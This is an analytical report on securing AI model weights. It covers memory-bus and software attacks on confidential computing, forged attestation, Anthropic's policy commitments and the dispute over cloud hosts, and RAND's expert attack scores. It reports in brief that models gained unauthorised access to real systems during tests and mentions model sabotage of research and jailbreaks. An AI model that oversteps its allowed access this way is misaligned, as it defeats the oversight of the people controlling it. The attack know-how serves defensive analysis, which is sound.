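Academic researchers test cloud hardware more directly than auditors do, by attacking the chips and publishing the results. Since late 2025, they have broken confidential computing several times, twice with parts that cost under $200.

### Devices on the memory bus

In a confidential-computing server, the processor encrypts data before sending it along the memory bus, the wires that connect the processor to the memory modules. Intel's SGX technology protects part of a program, while its TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine.

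In four recent attacks, researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. The attacker generally also needs control of the server's system software, which a dishonest cloud provider already has. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built the first, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and then extended it to newer servers in an attack summarised in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, combines a similar device with active tampering.

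| Attack | Products tested | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory, and to read and write SGX memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
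| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key and forged reports; on AMD, a program's signing keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and server SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | On TDX, forged reports and the memory of protected virtual machines |

Battering RAM bypasses a firmware fix that AMD released for an earlier attack. In 2024, some of the same researchers had broken AMD's protection with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. The new interposer behaves normally while the server starts up and runs its checks, and begins its attack only afterwards.

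WireTap and TEE.fail only observe traffic on the memory bus. The same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted output, so an observer can learn to recognise values without breaking the cipher. Consumer versions of SGX avoided this by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel dropped that protection on servers when it raised the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has since discontinued the consumer version, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against these attacks, therefore calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

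The WireTap team extracted its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. An article quoted in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, put TEE.fail at three minutes, which presumably leaves out the preparation. Earlier work had put the cost of a similar setup at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues carried out TEE.fail with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The Intel machine they attacked had "UpToDate" status, so a customer checking its report would have found nothing wrong. Their AMD result was narrower, because they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption program running inside the protected machine, rather than the keys the chip uses for attestation.

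DDRop tampers with memory rather than only observing it. It blocks some updates to memory, and the processor accepts the old data as new because it can confirm that the data is encrypted but not that it is current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to read another virtual machine's memory. They also started a rogue virtual machine and gave it the measurement, or software fingerprint, of a legitimate one, and Intel's trusted firmware issued a valid report for it. Intel's optional cryptographic integrity setting would prevent them from reading another machine's memory but not from forging a report. The effect on AMD's product was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

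DDRop's newer board is also harder to spot than the equipment used in TEE.fail, which was bulky and required slowing the memory down. The board runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes.

### What a forged report would release

For model weights, a forged attestation report is more dangerous than a brief look at one server's memory. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. If a forged report contained a measurement that two people had already approved, the key service would send the key to the attacker's machine without asking anyone to approve the request. The attacker could then copy the decrypted weights, and the log would show an ordinary server startup.

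A thief might not need to enter the developer's data centre to do this. Once Chuang and colleagues had the key from one Intel machine, they could sign forged reports on any processor. So she could buy a server of the right model, extract its key in her own workshop and send a forged report from there. The report would pass all the checks described for the Weight Custody Manifest unless the chip maker had learned that the key was stolen. She would still have to reach the key service over the network and obtain the encrypted weights, so the developer should restrict access to both.

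A key service can also refuse unfamiliar machines. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure location or, more strictly, accepting only listed processors. Several blockchain projects have begun to do this. Intel similarly suggests that server owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. With such a list, a thief has to get past the guards and attack one of the listed machines. Adding a machine to the list is then as sensitive as adding a measurement and should require the same two approvals.

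Researchers at TU Dresden examined attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection, and found that an attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, the problem affected a system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages, and it arose because the protocol checks what software a server runs but not where the server is. The Weight Custody Manifest ties its reports to a temporary key pair, so its developers have good reason to test it against the same attack.

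### Attacks that need no visit

A dishonest host can sometimes get the same result with software alone. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that misdirects the processor's internal memory traffic while the server starts. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time, gave a malicious host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory, and let the host forge the machine's attestation reports. The researchers had told AMD in August 2025, and AMD issued firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) described a second software-only attack through the same part of the processor, which also forged attestation reports.

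Firmware updates help only if key services reject machines that lack them. AMD's reports therefore include the firmware version, but the version is reliable only while the key that signs the report stays secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's third-generation server processor, that extracted the root secret from which the chip derives that key. Someone with this secret could sign a report listing the latest firmware regardless of what the machine is running. A cautious key service operator would stop accepting that generation of processor.

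These flaws are easier to exploit than the memory bus in one respect, because an intruder who has taken over the host's software can do so from another country, without an accomplice in the building. They are also easier to fix. AMD can repair many of them with an update, whereas Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

### GPUs and shared servers

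The processor attacks matter even though weights in use spend most of their time in GPU memory, because the GPU's protection depends on the processor. According to *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads across many servers, an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode must be paired with a processor that also supports confidential computing, and the processor is the anchor for attestation.

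Chuang and colleagues showed how a compromised processor undermines the GPU's attestation. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and a language-model application then passed NVIDIA's check while running with no protection. They didn't need to break the GPU or extract its signing key.

The lack of a published break of the GPU's own protection is only mildly reassuring. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so fewer outsiders can look for flaws. Researchers have also attacked weights directly. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

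GPUs have a separate problem when customers share a server. Rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can change the contents of neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of two such attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. In the GeForge demonstration, a program on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, gained full control of the host computer. On a shared server, one customer's program could use such control to reach another customer's data.

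NVIDIA had recommended error correction, which repairs small changes in memory, as the defence against Rowhammer. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported that four University of Toronto researchers then defeated error correction on four NVIDIA workstation cards with an attack called GPUThor. An ordinary GPU program with no special permissions gained full control of the host. The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack on 29 April 2026 and published on 25 August, when there was still no patch.

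GPUThor is easy to notice because, on one card with error correction on, it forced a reset every two hours, which killed everyone's programs, and within a day the card marked itself as due for replacement. The result also does not carry over directly to the chips that serve the largest models, which generally use a different type of memory from the GDDR6 on these cards. RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines with other organisations would remove the risk from strangers but not from the developer's own staff, because a researcher allowed to run any code on a GPU could try to break out of her restricted environment.

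### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD exclude the memory-bus attacks from the protection they promise. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail, and it said the same about tampering like Battering RAM's in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel declined to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

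The chip makers have a reasonable argument. Their server products are meant for data centres, where the operator supplies the guards and locks, and Intel had written in 2021 that its memory encryption gave only limited protection against someone with physical access. Stronger encryption reduces performance and limits how much memory a server can protect, which customers with ordinary workloads would notice every day. The bus attacks also require both physical access to the machine and control of its software.

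The argument is much weaker when the customer distrusts the operator. Many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider, but the provider employs the guards. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among companies large and small that use or sell the technology. Systems built on these chips also inherit the limits on which attacks are covered. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of large generative models, excludes memory-bus interposers and swapped GPUs from the attacks it considers.

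AMD has fixed some flaws that its threat model excludes. In December 2025 it released fixes for a flaw that could let an attacker run code on its security processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as requiring physical access and falling outside the threat model. AMD also released a firmware fix for the 2024 memory attack. It most likely fixed these flaws because it could do so in firmware, whereas stopping TEE.fail would need a redesigned chip. A developer should therefore take "out of scope" to mean that the vendor may not repair a flaw, and should still plan for the attack.

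Intel and AMD do not claim that their current server processors resist physical attack, as RAND's SL4 benchmark requires.

### From the laboratory to a guarded data centre

The price of the parts is a poor measure of how hard a theft would be. The $159 for DDRop excludes research and assembly, and nine researchers worked on it. They have since released the board designs and firmware, so a later attacker can skip much of that effort. An amateur in RAND's scheme could afford the parts, but could not easily open a particular server in a guarded building or take control of its software.

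Laboratory experiments show that these attacks are possible and roughly what the equipment costs. The researchers did not have to get past guards, however, and their results are not evidence that anyone has used such an attack in a working data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get physical access: a dishonest technician or contractor, tampering with equipment during delivery, and an order from a government or police force. A criminal group could bribe a technician and might manage to tamper with a delivery. A state can do both with more patience, for instance by placing someone in the job years ahead, and it can also order a provider in its territory to open the rack. DDRop needs only one brief visit, after which the attacker works entirely through software.

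A skilled criminal group could forge reports on its own server, without access to the building. A developer can counter this fairly cheaply by accepting only machines on an approved list.

Protecting the listed machines requires physical measures. A developer that owns its servers can inspect the memory slots when a machine arrives and after every repair, but one that rents them has to rely on the provider to do this. The two-person rule can also help. If nobody may open a server without a colleague from another team present, a bribed technician needs an accomplice to install an interposer. The rule does much less against a government order, which can bind both people.

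## What AI developers say they have done, and the dispute over cloud hosts

A developer that rents servers relies on the cloud provider to guard them, so its promises about securing its weights also depend on the provider. Anthropic has published such promises since September 2023, when it released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's promises have drawn a detailed public challenge over what they mean when the weights are in data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

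### The 2025 standard

Anthropic's policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. The company first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed this level, but it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the security half of the standard, the company commits to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

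Anthropic listed six ways an attacker might reach the weights: employees' devices, the supply chain, physical intrusion or coercion, its cloud systems, expanding limited access, and removing data. It included attacks on cloud providers under the supply chain, so it considered the possibility that a third party had hacked a host.

The company reported more than 100 new controls. Besides two-party control and limits on outgoing data, it singled out two:

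- **Allowlisting.** Staff devices run only software that the company has approved. Anthropic says that this, together with software that watches for intrusions, blocks "less sophisticated malware". It would do less against an attacker who exploits a zero-day in a program already on the list.
- **Control of code changes.** In code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, every change carries a cryptographic signature, a named team owns each critical part, and some changes need extra reviews. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires two people to approve every update to sensitive code, and Anthropic's phrase "some changes" does not show whether it meets that. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially minor updates to code that people have already approved.

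Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2% in "security and security-adjacent roles". That figure meets the company's own minimum but does not show how many of those people work on protecting weights.

All this comes from Anthropic's own description. The company holds several certifications that required outside audits, including SOC 2 Type 2, and it wrote that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its first ASL-3 design. Its account does not include their findings, so outsiders cannot tell which weaknesses the auditors found or whether the company fixed them all.

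### Which attackers the standard leaves out

| Attacker | Position under the ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups and terrorist organisations | In scope |
| Corporate espionage teams | In scope |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad techniques that do not single out Anthropic | In scope |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process weights | In scope |
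| Insiders who have such access, or can request it for a limited time | Out of scope |
| Insiders working for a state | Out of scope |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks on zero-days | Out of scope |

Anthropic classifies an insider as "sophisticated" if they can request access to model weights and "basic" if they cannot, regardless of technical skill.

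Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover an engineer who requests access to a saved copy of the weights, or a colleague who approves the request and could make such a request herself. Two-party control may still stop a dishonest engineer, but the standard does not guarantee it. Anthropic claims that the control makes the compromise of any one user account less likely to expose the weights, which mainly concerns outsiders using stolen accounts. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders with real access, so ASL-3 is less demanding than SL3 on this point, despite the matching number.

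The exclusion dates from 14 May 2025, shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made the change because it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft. It therefore considered that the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. Its other concern was a model sabotaging research inside the company, which does not generally require anyone to steal the model.

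The first part of this reasoning has a weakness, because the number of people who could steal a model is a poor guide to how many could use it once stolen. One insider who published the file would give an unguarded copy to everyone with enough hardware to run it. The reasoning is stronger if the insider sells the file to one buyer, or if it is doubtful that the model has dangerous abilities, as it was with Claude Opus 4. In the same month, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats.

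### What changed in 2026

The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The earlier versions used what Anthropic called "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

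Anthropic's plans for its own conduct include maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It lists security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only among its recommendations. Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need that level of security once its models could replace the scarce experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons, or could do the work of top research teams in fields that affect the balance of power. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI judged it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

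The new policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to disclose noteworthy changes, which makes these reports firmer evidence than an ordinary announcement. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights, several of which add detail to the 2025 account:

- only company-managed devices that it has explicitly approved can sign in to systems containing weights;
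- holders of privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour;
- sensitive systems reject a valid credential if the request comes from outside approved network locations;
- cloud rules stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter.

The third control makes a stolen credential much less useful, because the thief must also get inside the approved network. The fourth addresses the untracked copies that a two-party rule cannot protect, at least within the cloud accounts that the rules cover.

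Anthropic's list of excluded attackers stayed almost the same, but its stated reason changed. In May 2025 it wrote that its models' capabilities did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and leading states would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but the second is an admission about the company's defences and would still apply if the models became more dangerous.

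In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic says that by early April it considered its model Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company says it has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

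Anthropic did not say how much it had reduced standing access. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 included a proposal to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" through multiparty authorisation and code review (Anthropic, 2026). The work in 2026 shows that two-party control, in place since 2025, had left some accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. It does not show that the plan had failed, because access to those systems is broader than access to the weights themselves.

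Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals that the company still wants to achieve and grades itself on. According to the policy, these goals are not hard commitments. The table separates them from the controls Anthropic says it already has. The goals in the last three rows come from the roadmap as updated on 19 October 2026.

| Subject | What Anthropic says is in place | What Anthropic says it is aiming for |
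|---|---|---|
| Access by staff | Approval by a second person, hourly sign-in for privileged accounts, fewer accounts with standing access | Better defences against sophisticated insiders (2025) |
| Outgoing data | Preliminary bandwidth limits, outgoing traffic blocked by default on its clusters | Limits low enough that a thief could hardly remove the weights undetected (2025) |
| Isolated networks | Prototype environments running trial workloads | Systems that answer users running in isolated environments "in the near future" |
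| Monitoring | Central logs with automated detection of anomalies | Comprehensive records of all critical AI development work, analysed by AI, by January 2027 |
| Data-centre buildings | Layered security and guest management at its offices | Physical security for data centres, among improvements due by July 2027 |

The row on isolated networks shows a change in Anthropic's view. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its staff, and it planned to run some working systems that way. It had put most of its effort into the computing environments and had not focused on matching physical security. The prototypes can show whether researchers could tolerate the restrictions, but they are not evidence that the restrictions would keep out a state.

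The company also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which resembles the checks for hidden data that Rinberg and colleagues proposed. Anthropic said it aimed for high assurance that nobody has altered the model's output, but it published no estimate of how much stolen data could get past the check.

Several of Anthropic's disclosures show how stated safeguards can fall short. In February 2026 the company wrote that its staff's review of commands proposed by Claude Code appears weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, another case of approval fatigue. In July it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests because it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and an outside evaluator's configuration was wrong. Anthropic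 says its internal security did not contribute to those incidents.

A third case concerns the filters that block help with biological weapons, which were part of the ASL-3 standard from the start. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that these filters had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. None of these cases involved stolen weights, but they are a reason to treat "we have implemented" as a claim about the main route and to ask separately about exceptions.

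These documents also contain little about what the law requires. The Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but Anthropic says it did not design the policy to be comprehensive. Anthropic addresses laws such as California's SB 53, which covers frontier AI developers, in separate compliance documents. A developer could therefore breach its voluntary policy without breaching a legal duty, or the reverse. The dispute over cloud hosts is about the voluntary policy.

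### The case that Anthropic's hosts could take the weights

While the May 2025 version of the policy was in force, Habryka argued on the discussion forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking it. He posted on the day Anthropic announced that it would also host Claude in Microsoft's data centres. His argument has four steps:

1. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and it makes no exception for teams at Google, Microsoft or Amazon.
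2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably on servers in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of the companies ordered a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to those servers. It could also alter the records of who had entered, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

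The first two steps are fairly well supported. The policy names corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the places that serve its most capable commercial models. The third is plausible because the host employs the guards and keeps the entry logs. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in the host's buildings or access logs that the host could not alter, though he inferred this without direct evidence.

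The fourth step is a technical judgement, which Habryka supported by citing a paper on confidential computing that Anthropic published with Irregular. The paper describes what a data centre would need to protect a model even from someone who has the hardware. Most of those measures were not standard practice, and Habryka took the paper's existence as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet have them.

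Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied publicly that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including cloud environments, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even if the host's senior executives wanted to. He said that if so, he agreed Anthropic was keeping its commitment. According to Habryka, Clinton then answered very briefly that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

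Clinton's first reply matches a line in the 2025 account, which requires outside partners to have "equivalent security controls". Anthropic lists multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, role-based access, software integrity checks, logical separation, protection against insider threats, audit logs, penetration testing and approval for access to model deployments. Controls like these would make theft much harder for a single technician at Amazon or Google. They would protect far less against the scenario Habryka described, because the host itself operates them. Even if two of the host's employees must approve an action, an executive could instruct both to approve it.

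A commenter defended the hosts by citing AWS's Nitro servers, which AWS staff cannot log in to, and added that being able to stand next to a server does not give access to what is on it. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a very long history of success.

Each was right about a different attacker. AWS's design is good evidence of protection against a lone operator, even a highly privileged one, but not against AWS's management, which could in principle have the company sign software that allowed a theft. A host already has the physical access and software control that the laboratory attacks generally needed. No published attack on a working Nitro server shows how much time or skill a host's own team would need.

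### Whether a host's staff are insiders

Clinton's second reply works only if people at the hosts count as insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued that they do. He pointed to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported a broad reading. He also thought this broad category was natural, because people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and the company has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them.

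Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broad reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought the definition would cover fewer outsiders than Anthropic employees.

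The policy's wording caused part of the disagreement. It defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", which could include many people who run a data centre. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves and, after asking colleagues, was not sure why the text was worded differently. Habryka replied that this brought back the original problem. Most data-centre managers and executives are not authorised to read the weights, so on Karnofsky's reading they are not sophisticated insiders and are not exempt.

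Anthropic therefore has two possible defences, which do little to support each other. If a host's staff are insiders, the company has kept its promise, but the promise does not cover anyone at the host who can reach the servers. If they are outsiders, the promise covers corporate espionage by the host, and Anthropic needs to show that hosts cannot read the weights in use. Karnofsky guessed that people who can log in to the same machines without authorised access would find it quite difficult to remove the weights, but said he was not confident.

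Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers, applies its definitions of insider risk to them, and treats partners' environments separately. He estimated a 75% chance that a neutral judge would agree with him. He also reported that several language models gave the same reading, which is weak evidence because a model's answer can depend heavily on how someone asks.

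Another commenter worried that even if the exemption covers only Anthropic's own staff, a company that exempts a large share of its technical staff might not be well protected against organised crime, because criminals commonly break in by hacking an employee and using her access. The policy still seems to cover criminals who do this, since the exemption concerns what insiders do themselves. In practice, though, the defences have to block the same actions from the same account whether the employee or a criminal is using it, and the company may not be able to tell which from the logs at first.

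### How likely such a theft is

Habryka guessed, without data, that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three hosts had a corporate espionage team capable of stealing model weights, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had such teams and thought executives were unlikely to approve a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

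Max Hodak, who argued with Habryka on Twitter, thought the chance of a theft was practically zero, because it would probably be a felony and would permanently damage the company that committed it. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of a host's market value depends on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The theft then adds about 3% to the company's expected value, so it pays if being caught would cost less than 30% of that value. Hodak answered that executives facing prison do not decide this way. Habryka cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a large company committed fraud for what he considered a smaller gain.

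The comparison with Volkswagen shows that large companies sometimes take such risks, but it is little evidence of how often they do. Many people would also have to keep a theft secret, including the engineers who later worked with the stolen model. Habryka's stronger point is that the policy lists the kinds of attacker Anthropic promises to resist and does not limit that promise to attackers with a strong motive. A host that is also developing rival models has more reason than most companies to want Claude's weights.

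Karnofsky thought the scenario added little risk of the kind the standard was meant to reduce. For models at this level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists or small groups, who would get the weights from a theft by Microsoft only if Microsoft then lost them. Habryka accepted this as a reasonable priority but said the policy should state it. He was also unsure whether strong security at AI companies was good for the world. If rivals can steal a model, he suggested, companies may hesitate to spend enormous sums racing to build it, and other countries could use a stolen copy to check whether it threatens them. That argument assumes that whoever steals the weights would handle them at least as carefully as the developer, and criminals or a rival state might not.

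### What would settle the dispute

Anthropic could settle what its policy means by stating whether a host's staff are in scope. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. The February 2026 risk report kept corporate espionage in scope and repeated the old definition of a sophisticated insider, but its appendix on weight security did not mention the hosts' staff. The report also softened the promise to say that ASL-3 safeguards "aim to be" highly protective against most attackers. A host's ability to read the weights would therefore be a gap in Anthropic's defences, but no longer clearly a breach of its policy.

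An audit could partly answer whether a cloud host can read the weights. The auditor would need to be independent of both the developer and the host, and able to inspect server rooms without notice, compare the entry logs with its own records, and examine the software beneath the customer's virtual machines. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review checks whether the company followed its procedures and does not judge the results.

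An experiment would be more convincing. A developer and a host could load a worthless model onto a standard server, give a hired team the access that the host's management has, and ask the team to extract the weights. Habryka claimed that a mildly sophisticated team could extract weights from the typical rack that holds Claude. If several good teams failed, his fourth step would look much weaker, but if one succeeded in a week, the hosts' assurances about their staff would not be enough.

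A technical remedy would be attested key release, with the key service outside the host's control. This would make theft by the host harder and easier to notice, but it would not prove theft impossible, given the published attacks on server processors.

Anthropic is also building its own data centres, so it won't have to trust a cloud host's management with the models it keeps there. It will have to provide the guards, locks and inspections itself, and it added a physical security goal to its roadmap only in October 2026. The security of models it still sells through other companies' clouds would continue to depend on those companies.

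Anthropic also suggests a political solution in its policy's recommendations for the most capable future models. It writes that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could then host a competitor's model without the competitor having to defend against them. The regime would have to be able to detect a theft ordered by the host's own executives.

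## Expert assessments of which attackers can be stopped

Nobody has run an experiment that would settle whether a cloud host could take Anthropic's weights, or more broadly which attackers a developer can stop. A company can't test its defences by hiring an intelligence service to attack it for three years. People who have defended large companies or worked for governments can still offer informed judgements. RAND tried to collect these in 2024, and later assessments use the scale from that work.

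### How RAND turned interviews into scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts, though its conclusion gives the number as 31. Six were government specialists in information security, six were prominent security specialists from industry, and two were experts on insider threats. The other 18 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. More than half of the interviewees had ties to the kind of company the study would advise. Their interests may differ, since a head of security may want a bigger budget and a head of research may want fewer restrictions.

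The study groups 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to reach the weights or get closer to them, into nine categories. RAND included a vector if it found a documented case of success, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. Part of the list therefore depends on testimony that outsiders cannot check.

The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker grades, on a scale of 1 to 5. Each point covers a 20-percentage-point band, from a chance of success of up to 20% for a score of 1 to more than 80% for a score of 5. RAND then showed the experts provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them in person. Some experts gave only ranges or comments, so the final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average.

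Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An expert who sees a provisional score first may be more inclined to accept it. If nobody challenged a score, the experts could have agreed with it, or none of them may have had a firm view.

The table gives one vector from each category, with the scores from RAND.

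| Category | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Ready access to many zero-days (flaws the vendor has not found or fixed) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Social engineering, or deceiving people into helping | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access-control system | Flaws in that system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
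| Bypassing the main security system | Less secure extra copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

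Across the full list, the number of vectors that score 4 or 5 rises from none for amateurs to two for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5.

For these scores, RAND asked the experts to imagine an attack on an average technology company with ordinary security, roughly SL1. It counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that a state has a better than 80% chance of stealing a model. A theft that took three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, would succeed about half the time, though an attacker who failed on one route could try another.

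### What only states are likely to manage

RAND reported that eight attack vectors are probably infeasible for the three lower grades of attackers (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for OC4 or OC5. But its table contains nine vectors that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for a higher grade. Excluding military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5, leaves eight.

| Attack vector | What it involves | OC4 | OC5 |
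|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate placement | Training someone and getting them hired | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | Using investments, grants or legal pressure to make the company give access | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | Getting past locks, badges and cameras | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | Taking equipment by force | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks | Inferring secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions | 2 | 3 |
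| Penetrating hardware security | Defeating the physical protection of a device | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | Recovering weights through the model's own interface | 2 | 3 |
| Intentional backdoors | Planting weaknesses in security algorithms, protocols or products | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | Seizing the site | 1 | 2 |

Two-party control directly addresses only one of these, candidate placement. RAND describes adversaries who train people before they apply for sensitive jobs and help them become strong candidates. Many companies select staff by similar criteria, so a state can use an agent it trained years earlier without a particular company in mind. Under a two-party rule, one planted engineer cannot open the weights alone. The state must also place a second agent or win over a colleague, which takes more resources and risks exposing the first agent.

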